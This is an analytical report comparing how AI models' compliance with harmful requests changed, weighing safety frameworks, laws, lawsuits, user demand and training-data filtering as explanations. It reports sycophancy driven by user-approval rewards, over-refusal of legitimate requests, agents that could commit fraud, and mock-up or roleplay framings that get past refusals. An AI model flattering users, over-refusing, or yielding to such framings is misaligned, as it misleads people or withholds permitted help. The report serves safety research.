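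Anthropic attributes such differences to updates to the test. But Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 have the same scores in both tables, to the second decimal place, which would be unlikely if they had been rerun on a changed test. Anthropic may have rerun only Opus 4.8. If so, Opus 5 can fairly be compared with Opus 4.8 in the newer table, but a comparison with Sonnet 5 is doubtful.

GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest new model, refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. Cybersecurity is the only one of the test's five subjects where Luna did better than Sol. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

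### Requests for phishing messages and scams

A phishing message impersonates a trusted sender, such as a bank, to get the reader's password or money. Writing one requires no secret technical knowledge. A model can write fluent messages in any language and tailor them to each victim at almost no cost. Like exploits, phishing messages have legitimate uses, since companies send fake ones to train their staff.

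It is harder for a model to give a safe partial answer to a phishing request than to a hacking request. Under safe-completion training, it can explain in general terms how a kind of exploit works, which is useful and fairly harmless because the explanation is a long way from working code. A generic scam email, however, is already most of the finished product. The model can explain how to recognise scams, but if it writes a sample, it has more or less complied.

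Neither company's main tables report these requests separately. The closest category in OpenAI's tables is nonviolent illicit behaviour, the only one in which each ChatGPT model up to GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the one before. The reasoning models also improved. OpenAI reported a statistically significant gain for GPT-5.4 Thinking over GPT-5.2 Thinking, which it treated as the predecessor because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. But this category combines fraud with other nonviolent offences, so a model could improve on the others and remain just as willing to write a scam.

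Anthropic's test of single harmful messages covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The share of messages that received harmless answers fell from 97.46% with Opus 4.8 to 96.34% with Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the decline to illegal drugs and disordered eating, so fraud probably contributed little to it. This is weak evidence that compliance with fraud requests stayed stable, and it doesn't show how often Opus 4.8 complied with them.

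Two of Anthropic's observations about Opus 5 bear more directly on scams. First, Anthropic's reviewers found that failures in several subjects clustered in requests presented as a mock-up, a story or a roleplay. Asking for a mock-up is a natural way to request a fake bank notice and barely disguises the request. Second, Opus 5 sometimes explained a refusal too thoroughly. When it declined to help with coordinated posting from fake social media accounts, its explanation could help the user anticipate how platforms detect such accounts. A grader checking only for a refusal would have passed that answer.

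### Agents and fraud

Models that can browse, fill in forms and send messages can commit parts of a fraud themselves. A test that scores only the final reply could miss this, because an agent might submit a forged claim and then end with a sensible warning about honesty.

OpenAI's agent tests grade a model's actions as well as its replies, and include chats in which the model can act through connected services. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles agent requests to commit fraud, or to help plan violent attacks, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no rate for fraud, so the size of the improvement is unclear. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Sol as "generally better" than its predecessor at recognising harmful agent requests, which leaves room for exceptions.

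Anthropic reports refusal rates for a broader set of 112 harmful tasks, in which the model controls a computer in a closed test environment. The tasks cover surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 4.8 refused 81.70% of them and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. Anthropic says the gains in refusals were concentrated in tasks that involved compiling information on private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. This is the clearest published sign that a newer model has become stricter about fraud, although the refusal rate for fraudulent documents alone could be higher or lower than the average.

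Anthropic also tested whether models would run a political influence campaign through fake accounts, which resembles a large scam more than ordinary political speech. The fully trained models refused, as earlier models had.

### Did general training reduce fraud?

Fraud has no capability threshold, so it doesn't trigger dedicated safeguards as cybersecurity does. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran the tests above without deployment filters. Any improvement must therefore have come from how the companies trained the models. It may have been a by-product of better general training. OpenAI's results on nonviolent illicit behaviour fit this explanation, since the company attributes GPT-5's gains there to safe-completion training, which it applied across subjects.

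If general training were the main cause, a model that became stricter about malicious code should also have become stricter about fraud and similar abuse. Anthropic's two agent tests make it possible to check this. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse. Scores for the Opus models come from the newer card.

| Change of model | Malicious coding | Malicious computer use |
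|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | 23.4% to 7.6% | 15.2% to 15.3% |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 10.6% to 11.0% | 18.3% to 6.3% |
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 3.8% to 9.8% | 6.3% to 14.3% |

Sonnet became much stricter about code and didn't change on computer use. Opus did the reverse, and Mythos became looser on both. The gap between the changes on code and computer use is about −16 points for Sonnet and +12 for Opus. Training that made a model more cautious everywhere would not produce gaps this large in opposite directions.

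The computer-use tasks are only partly about fraud, and three pairs of models from one company are a small sample. Still, the results are some evidence that refusals improve where a developer trains for them. That training need not be public or tied to a threshold. OpenAI says that since GPT-5.5 it has trained its models to act safely, as well as answer safely, in simulated agent tasks built from real security-related traffic. This training may also have made the models more cautious about fraud by agents, or OpenAI may have trained for fraud separately. Astra's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

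## Regulation and safety frameworks as explanations

Written rules could explain why compliance fell in some categories and not in others. Developers set some of these rules in their own safety frameworks, which call for stronger safeguards once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and legislatures set the rest. The two kinds of rules would produce different patterns, so the dates and categories of the changes in compliance can help distinguish their effects.

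### What each explanation predicts

The framework explanation depends on three premises:

1. A developer lists certain dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold in one of them.
2. The developer keeps the promise, even when the safeguards are expensive or annoy users.
3. The safeguards make the model or its filters refuse more requests.

If all three hold, compliance should fall in the listed categories, starting with the first model that the developer places above the threshold. It should fall most at companies with such frameworks and should not fall in the same company's weaker models. Let $a$ be a listed category and $b$ an unlisted one. At the release that crosses the threshold, the explanation predicts

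$$\Delta C_a - \Delta C_b < 0,$$

where $\Delta C$ is the change in a category's compliance rate. A gap of this kind isn't proof, because it also appears when models already refuse nearly everything in $b$ and only $a$ has room to fall.

The regulation explanation assumes that a law penalises a kind of output, that the developer expects the authorities to enforce it, and that changing the model's answers is the cheapest way to obey it. If so, compliance with harmful requests should change in the category the law covers, close to the date when the law takes effect, and in the markets where it applies. The third assumption is the weakest, because a company can often satisfy a law by publishing a document, checking ages or deleting posts. The prediction about markets is hard to test because developers usually release the same model worldwide, although filters are easier to vary by country.

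### What the safety frameworks list

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, counted twelve developers with a published safety framework, including all four companies compared here.

| Developer | Framework | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
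| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

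Sexual content, hate, fraud and self-harm appear in none of these frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only the most severe risks, such as threats to human existence, and leaves such harms to the company's usage policy.

OpenAI explains its choices in more detail. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is net new if nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.

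OpenAI doesn't apply these criteria to the four missing categories in the document, but the reasons they would fail are fairly clear. Erotica is not severe in this sense. Fraud does enormous damage in total, but criminals ran large scams long before 2021. Self-harm is the hardest case, because a death is irremediable and OpenAI estimated that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. But people could already find methods and encouragement online in 2021, so the risk probably isn't net new.

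The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning with its products and its investigations of misuse.

A subject can have strict safeguards without being listed. OpenAI doesn't track nuclear weapons, partly because fully studying their development requires classified information, but it still builds safeguards against such requests and tests whether its models refuse them. Conventional bombs are missing from all four lists, but Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that all four chatbots in the GAO's test of attack planning refused at first. They probably refused because of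 their ordinary safety training.

Only xAI's framework sets a maximum compliance rate. The August 2025 version allowed xAI to deploy a model that answered fewer than 5% of restricted queries. In Marshall and colleagues' biology test, Grok 4.20 answered about 20% of the high-risk prompts in the first run and 32% in July 2026. The two tests use different queries, so the higher rates do not show that Grok exceeded xAI's limit.

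### What the laws require of a model's answers

| Law | Date | Categories affected | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force from 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybercrime | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks; no rule on particular answers |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate images | From 2 December 2026 | Sexual images of real people, child sexual abuse material | No generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
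| US Take It Down Act | Signed 19 May 2025, platform duties from 19 May 2026 | Sexual images of real people | A ban on publishing such images, and removal within 48 hours of a request; no rule on what a model generates |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybercrime | Published frameworks and reports; no rule on particular answers |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Self-harm, sexual content for minors | A protocol to stop companion chatbots producing suicide or self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services |
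| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybercrime | Published frameworks and incident reports; no rule on particular answers |

Only the EU ban and SB 243 apply directly to what a model produces, and together they cover only self-harm and certain kinds of sexual content. None of the six laws covers hate speech, fraud or erotica about invented adults, so regulation does not explain changes in those categories.

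The EU added its ban through an amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. SB 243 covers "companion" chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs, and excludes tools used only for customer service or productivity. It is debatable whether the law covers ChatGPT. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. They must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from these users.

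SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and issue a report before they release a powerful model. They must also tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. A developer could comply fully even if its model answered dangerous questions more often than the previous one, as long as its published framework allowed it.

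The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. It lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both the EU code and SB 53, covers the same four.

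That document's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, and its middle tier for biology repeats the definition of High. OpenAI therefore met its legal duties largely by restating thresholds it had already chosen.

The law did require OpenAI to address one subject it had dropped, harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, has set no capability tiers, and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cybersecurity threshold, but the framework it published for SB 53 covers offensive cyber operations. By the following summer, Anthropic had cyber classifiers on its public models. SB 53 may have contributed, but the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks was also growing quickly.

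The legal threshold for severity, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, is far lower than OpenAI's. However, the harm must come from a single incident, which excludes most self-harm and fraud because the damage is spread over many separate victims. A large vehicle bomb could kill more than 50 people at once, but conventional explosives fit none of the four risks.

### Triggers and measured changes

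The table lists the main framework decisions, laws and lawsuits alongside the changes testers measured around the same time. The biology figures come from Marshall and colleagues' high-risk prompts, and the self-harm figures are failure rates in OpenAI's own tests.

| Date | Trigger | Measured change | Does the order fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | Opus 4 refuses over 90%; Sonnet 4, released without ASL-3, refuses 28.1% | Yes, for frameworks; no law yet applied |
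| July–August 2025 | OpenAI designates ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 High in biology; EU duties begin | Refusals 73.1% for o3, 73.4% for GPT-5 | No, for either explanation |
| August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI | Failures on self-harm instructions fall from 19.5% to 11.0% by 3 October | Yes, for lawsuits; SB 243 was not yet signed |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Refusals 73.4% for GPT-5, 73.3% for GPT-5.4 | No |
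| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | Self-harm failures flat from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, then down from 15.6% to 6.3% by June | Loosely |
| January 2026 | Governments block or investigate Grok | xAI limits its image tools; Reuters still gets sexualised images in February | Partly, for regulation |
| June–July 2026 | No new threshold; EU enforcement is weeks away | Refusals up 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, down 15 for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20 | No |
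| September 2026 | OpenAI designates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber | Public completion of exploit requests 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.4% for Astra | Yes, but the change is small |
| October 2026 | No new trigger | Self-harm failures up from 6.6% to 10.4% for Sol | No |
| December 2026 | EU ban on AI-made intimate images | OpenAI adds warnings and suspensions for abuse-material requests in November | Possibly; no rate measures it |

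Anthropic's biology safeguards fit the framework explanation best. In October 2024, in a dated history of its policy, the company described the safeguards it planned for ASL-3, including classifiers that would filter prompts and answers in real time. Seven months later it deployed such classifiers with the first model it treated as needing them. Its smaller models did not have them at first, but Anthropic (2026) now treats even Claude Haiku 5.5 as able to give novices significant help with known weapons and deploys matching filters with it.

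OpenAI's designation of GPT-5 is the clearest case where the framework explanation fails, unless OpenAI added filters to o3 after its release, which would have hidden a rise. OpenAI's fast GPT-5 model changed significantly in four categories that no framework covers. It did better on violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, and worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI also reported the decline on sexual exploitation, and its reviewers judged those failures to be of low severity.

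Google tightened Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards with new filters months after the model's release, without declaring that it had reached a critical threshold. The timing is only weak evidence that Google was preparing for the EU's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, because OpenAI and xAI faced the same law and their models' refusal rates fell in the same weeks.

Mistral Large 3 is another problem for the regulation explanation. Mistral, a French company, released it after the EU duties had begun, yet the model refused almost none of Weidener and colleagues' openly harmful prompts. Mistral may have broken no rule, since the European Commission could not yet impose fines and the stricter duties apply only to the most capable models. Still, if the law were driving refusals in Europe, it should have had some visible effect on the flagship model of Europe's best-known developer.

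Refusals also rose on some harmful requests for which Anthropic's framework sets no threshold. On Anthropic's tests without deployment safeguards, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and 82.6% of harmful computer tasks, up from 58.9%. It also helped with 98.9% of permitted security requests, up from 88.7%. However, Claude Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless answers on disordered eating than Opus 5, at 95.64% compared with 96.89%.

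Regulators had their clearest effect on Grok, although the Take It Down Act did not prevent the flood of images. The Act was already law, but it punished publication, and its duties for platforms did not start until May 2026. xAI changed its tools only after governments threatened or imposed blocks. Its January restriction on images of real people in revealing clothing applied where such images are illegal, a market-by-market pattern that would be expected if regulation explained the change. Like many responses to legal pressure, including parental controls, warnings and age checks, the restriction was a change to the product, and compliance tests mostly miss such changes.

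### Companies write their own frameworks

A safety framework can't explain much if it only records what the company already wanted to do. Companies choose the subjects their frameworks cover, set the thresholds, judge whether their models have crossed them, and can rewrite the text. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the new policy still relies largely on self-reporting.

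The timing of some revisions also invites suspicion. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and in June it released Claude Mythos 5, which it judged to be below the new threshold. The company said the new threshold tracked the threat better. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

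In August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Its framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. On the same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

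The 2025 text had said that OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and the new safeguards were expensive, so the rewriting may not have been a way out of an inconvenient promise. Monitoring the most capable training runs added about 20% to their computing cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its requirements were slowing releases and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These are signs that OpenAI accepts expense and delays for safety, but they reveal little about how often ChatGPT answers harmful questions, because most of the new controls concern what models do during training and internal use.

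The same-day release of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is better evidence against the objection. Anthropic put its new classifiers only on Opus 4, the model it could not confidently place below the threshold. If it had just become more cautious about biology, it could have put them on both. The written commitment seems to have determined where the safeguards went, even though Anthropic wrote it. The framework explains less about safeguards near the higher threshold. Opus 5.5 does not cross that threshold, but Anthropic still gave it broader safeguards than Opus 5, including limits on some legitimate biology research.

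### Laws that followed the changes

Much of the law requires what companies were already doing. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, two years before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it formalised practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". It set out its compliance plan on 19 December 2025, before any other major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In a June 2026 proposal for further legislation, Anthropic (2026) again limited the duties to four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons and offensive cyber operations. If companies help to shape the laws, the overlap between the laws and company policies is unsurprising and is poor evidence that the laws changed anything.

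Refusals of biology requests increased at different times at different companies, which fits the companies' own decisions better than any legal deadline. OpenAI's refusals were already high in the models that came before GPT-5, Anthropic's jumped in May 2025, and Google's rose in the summer of 2026. Companies can prepare for a law long before its deadline, but if that explained the increases, the companies subject to the law should have acted at roughly similar times.

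Laws can still make safety promises harder to abandon. Anthropic makes this argument for SB 53, which prevents a company from quietly dropping its published framework. But the law doesn't set a required refusal rate, and GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by about 15 points in the summer of 2026 while the law was in force. Future rules may go further. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the federal chatbot investigation, promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release.

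Lawsuits explain the changes on self-harm better than statutes do. OpenAI's parental controls and its October 2025 update both followed the Raine family's suit, and California's governor signed SB 243 ten days after the update. OpenAI could have anticipated the law, because the legislature had passed the bill in September, but the lawsuit came first. The suit also put pressure on OpenAI to change ChatGPT's answers, since the case is about what ChatGPT told one teenager.

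The explanation fits later results less well. Several families' lawsuits were pending in October 2026, when OpenAI's new models failed its self-harm test more often than their predecessors. Litigation and legislation also overlap, since SB 243 gives injured users the right to sue. Virginia and Oregon, however, brought their cases over Grok under general consumer protection laws and did not need a statute about AI.

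## Commercial demand and training data as explanations

Safety frameworks and laws don't explain some of the largest changes in OpenAI's tables. No framework lists gore, for instance, and none of the six laws covers it, yet GPT-5.5 Instant failed on gore twice as often as the model before it. Customers may have wanted less restrictive models, or the changes may be side effects of how companies train them.

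### What each explanation predicts

A refusal costs a company money when the user wanted the answer badly enough to go elsewhere. Allowing the content also has a cost, because it can drive away other customers, worry investors or provoke governments. Let $G$ be the income a company expects to keep or win by allowing a kind of content, and $L$ the income it expects to lose. On the demand explanation, the company loosens a category when

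$$G > L.$$

The commercial explanation predicts that models will comply more with requests for romantic roleplay and fiction, which many people want, but not with requests for extremist recruitment material, which few paying customers ask for. It also predicts access tiers for dual-use requests, because a company that sells exploit-writing only to vetted professionals collects most of $G$ and avoids most of $L$.

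The training-data explanation depends on how a model learns. In pretraining, it gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the company shows it examples of good answers and rewards responses that score well, which teaches it, among other things, when to refuse. The same examples or rewards can affect several categories. Training a model to write more vivid fiction, for example, could change how it handles both love scenes and murders. If this explanation is right, compliance should rise and fall together in categories that share data or rewards, and the changes should appear in tests run without product filters.

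### What users want

Evidence of demand is strongest for companionship. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that "companionship and therapy" was the most common use in an April 2025 Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users. The investment firm Ark Invest found that adult-focused AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Much of the demand for sexual content was therefore going to specialised services.

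By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists writing, coding and health as three of ChatGPT's most common uses. Some of that writing is presumably fiction, but neither OpenAI nor the survey reports how many people ask for anything the rules forbid.

There is even less evidence that refusals lose customers. Users have often complained about them, including a ChatGPT user who accused OpenAI of sterilising art and biologists whose routine analyses stopped halfway. Anthropic's ban on political content also drew complaints before it was removed. But none of these sources gives the number of cancelled subscriptions.

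The largest documented user backlash was about a model's personality. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost friendships and romantic relationships with the older model. Almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep it, fewer than one in 80,000 of the 500 million people who, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, used ChatGPT each week that spring. OpenAI still brought the old model back, so a small group of committed users can influence a product decision.

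OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the plan to allow erotica as one example of giving adults more freedom, and said that the company was not "the elected moral police of the world." Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that OpenAI had seen strong demand from users and might also want to win customers from companion apps such as Replika. Both accounts could be right, since the policy fit Altman's stated principle and also made commercial sense.

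xAI fits the demand explanation better. It sold Grok on its permissiveness and added a sexualised companion before OpenAI announced anything similar. Its first response to the scandal over Grok's images was to restrict the tools to paying subscribers, which kept the income from the most eager users. A newer company with fewer customers also has less to lose from causing offence.

### Where demand fails

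Access tiers in cybersecurity fit the commercial demand explanation. OpenAI lets vetted users get help with exploits that GPT-6 Astra almost never writes for the public. But OpenAI's safety framework required strict safeguards, so demand may explain only why the company built a way for professionals to get past them.

The commercial demand explanation also fits ordinary coding, though demand there led to fewer refusals of legitimate requests, not more help with crime. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 helped with more permitted security requests than Haiku 4.5 and refused more malicious ones. Programmers who pay for a coding tool want it to scan their own networks without refusing. Few of them want malware, so a company can serve them and still become stricter about harmful requests.

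Companionship is a problem for the demand explanation. If it is the most popular use, as the survey found, demand should have led OpenAI to relax its limits on emotional attachment. Instead, OpenAI tightened them with the October 2025 update, in the same month that Altman announced erotica for adults and shortly after the Raine family's lawsuit had made looser limits riskier.

ChatGPT's adult mode is even harder to explain by commercial demand. OpenAI put it on indefinite hold even though users wanted it, rivals were earning money from similar products, and the chief executive had promised it.

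The demand explanation can still fit what OpenAI did if $L$ was large enough. Investors were reportedly worried, and OpenAI said it preferred to work on things that mattered to more users, which is also a statement about demand. But $G > L$ then fits any outcome, because the relative size of $G$ and $L$ is inferred from whether the mode launches. Testing the explanation would require estimating both before the company decides, for example from cancellations after refusals. Ark Invest's figures are the nearest thing to such an estimate, and they pointed towards a launch. Demand therefore explains why OpenAI announced adult mode better than it explains what the company did afterwards.

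### The GPT-4o rollback

Customers can also influence a model without any executive deciding to relax a rule, because companies use customer feedback in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong in an update to GPT-4o that the company withdrew.

In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April 2025 update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy.

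A simple model shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal has weight $1-w$ and user approval has weight $w$. A candid answer scores $p_c$ on the main signal and $a_c$ on approval, and a flattering answer scores $p_f$ and $a_f$. The flattering answer gets the higher total when

$$\frac{w}{1-w} > \frac{p_c - p_f}{a_f - a_c}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once approval's weight is more than 0.75 times the main signal's, or about 43% of the total. OpenAI has not published its own numbers.

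The same thing could happen with harmful requests, because people usually dislike being refused. The pressure to comply would be strong where many sincere users want something the model should withhold, such as agreement with a delusion, and weak for nerve agents, which hardly anyone asks about. Approval signals could therefore make compliance differ by category even if a company applied them equally to every subject.

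OpenAI's April update flattered users, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none measured sycophancy. OpenAI gives no scores by harm category for the withdrawn version, so outsiders can't tell whether compliance rose for self-harm or any other category.

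OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by using a sycophancy score as a reward signal. The fast model scored 0.052 on OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live trials, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Some of OpenAI's most attached users may have valued the sycophancy, and the petition for GPT-4o followed.

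User preferences still affected which model answered. GPT-5 in ChatGPT used a router to send each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI trained the router partly on which responses users preferred and when they switched models. Compliance with requests for threatening hate had risen in one of these models and fallen in the other, so a change in the router could alter how ChatGPT handled hateful requests even if neither model changed.

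### Removing weapons text before training

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by removing documents from its pretraining data so that it never learns dangerous facts. Two teams tested this in August 2025 by training models from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns), which is small by current standards. They compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents and removed any training document that contained at least two of those terms, which eliminated 8.4% of the main training set. In one version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase of training and cleared nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

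The researchers tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the models never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' general abilities didn't measurably decline.

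The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Post-training protections failed more than ten times sooner. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a model that searches the web could find and use what the filter had removed.

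Anthropic's experiment also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness. They then trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one with the harmful documents removed and one without. Accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

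$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%.$$

Scores on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose didn't fall significantly. The effect is modest, partly because the unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model until it answered half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly.

The effect of filtering depended heavily on the filter's details. In a synthetic test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of their classifiers at spotting harmful documents. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filter.

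No one has exactly replicated either experiment, but a later study supports the general method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a stand-in for weapons knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which suggests that filtering could work in much larger models.

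Filtering training data changes the information a model can provide, but compliance rates mostly measure how often it answers. A filtered model might give a confident but false laboratory procedure, which Marshall and colleagues' biology test would count as an answer because it didn't check accuracy. Filtering could therefore make biological misuse harder without affecting the published rates.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that require no special knowledge, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers had found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to attack, perhaps because a model must have seen hateful text to recognise it. If so, the same filtering policy could make a model safer on biology and less safe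 on hate. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, which is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' view because medical questions depend on knowledge.

Developers disclose too little to show whether filtering contributed to the changes in biology. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open model, and has hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called the companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards often leave out how much data a developer removed.

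Pretraining seems to have had little to do with the rise in biology refusals. If OpenAI did filter GPT-4o's data, that didn't produce high refusal rates, since its GPT-4 series refused only about 11–26% of Marshall and colleagues' high-risk prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points within weeks because Google added filters to its service, which would not have involved pretraining a new model.

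Filtering training data may work less well for computer security, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. One alternative would be to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. A company could then make two versions from one training run and give only vetted users the version with dual-use skills. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this idea only on very small models, with Spanish and Wikipedia biology standing in for dangerous subjects.

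### The dip in GPT-5.5 Instant

GPT-5.5 Instant is the best test of whether failure rates in different categories rise and fall together. When OpenAI released it in May 2026, it did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore and both sexual categories, and an update later that month reversed the losses. OpenAI later scored all three versions in one table, so the changes below come from a single test. They are percentage-point changes in failure rate, so a minus sign means fewer failures.

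| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant to its May update |
|---|---|---|
| Gore | +20.8 | −19.3 |
| Sexual content | +5.2 | −15.3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | +4.3 | −16.2 |
| Extremism | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| Self-harm | +0.2 | −3.1 |
| Hate | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | −2.3 | −2.7 |

OpenAI's score for gore fell from 0.812 to 0.604 and then recovered to 0.797. But failure rates for the sexual categories ended at about 1%, more than ten points below GPT-5.3 Instant's. If the update had only undone a mistake, they should have returned to their old level, so OpenAI probably also trained the model specifically on sexual content.

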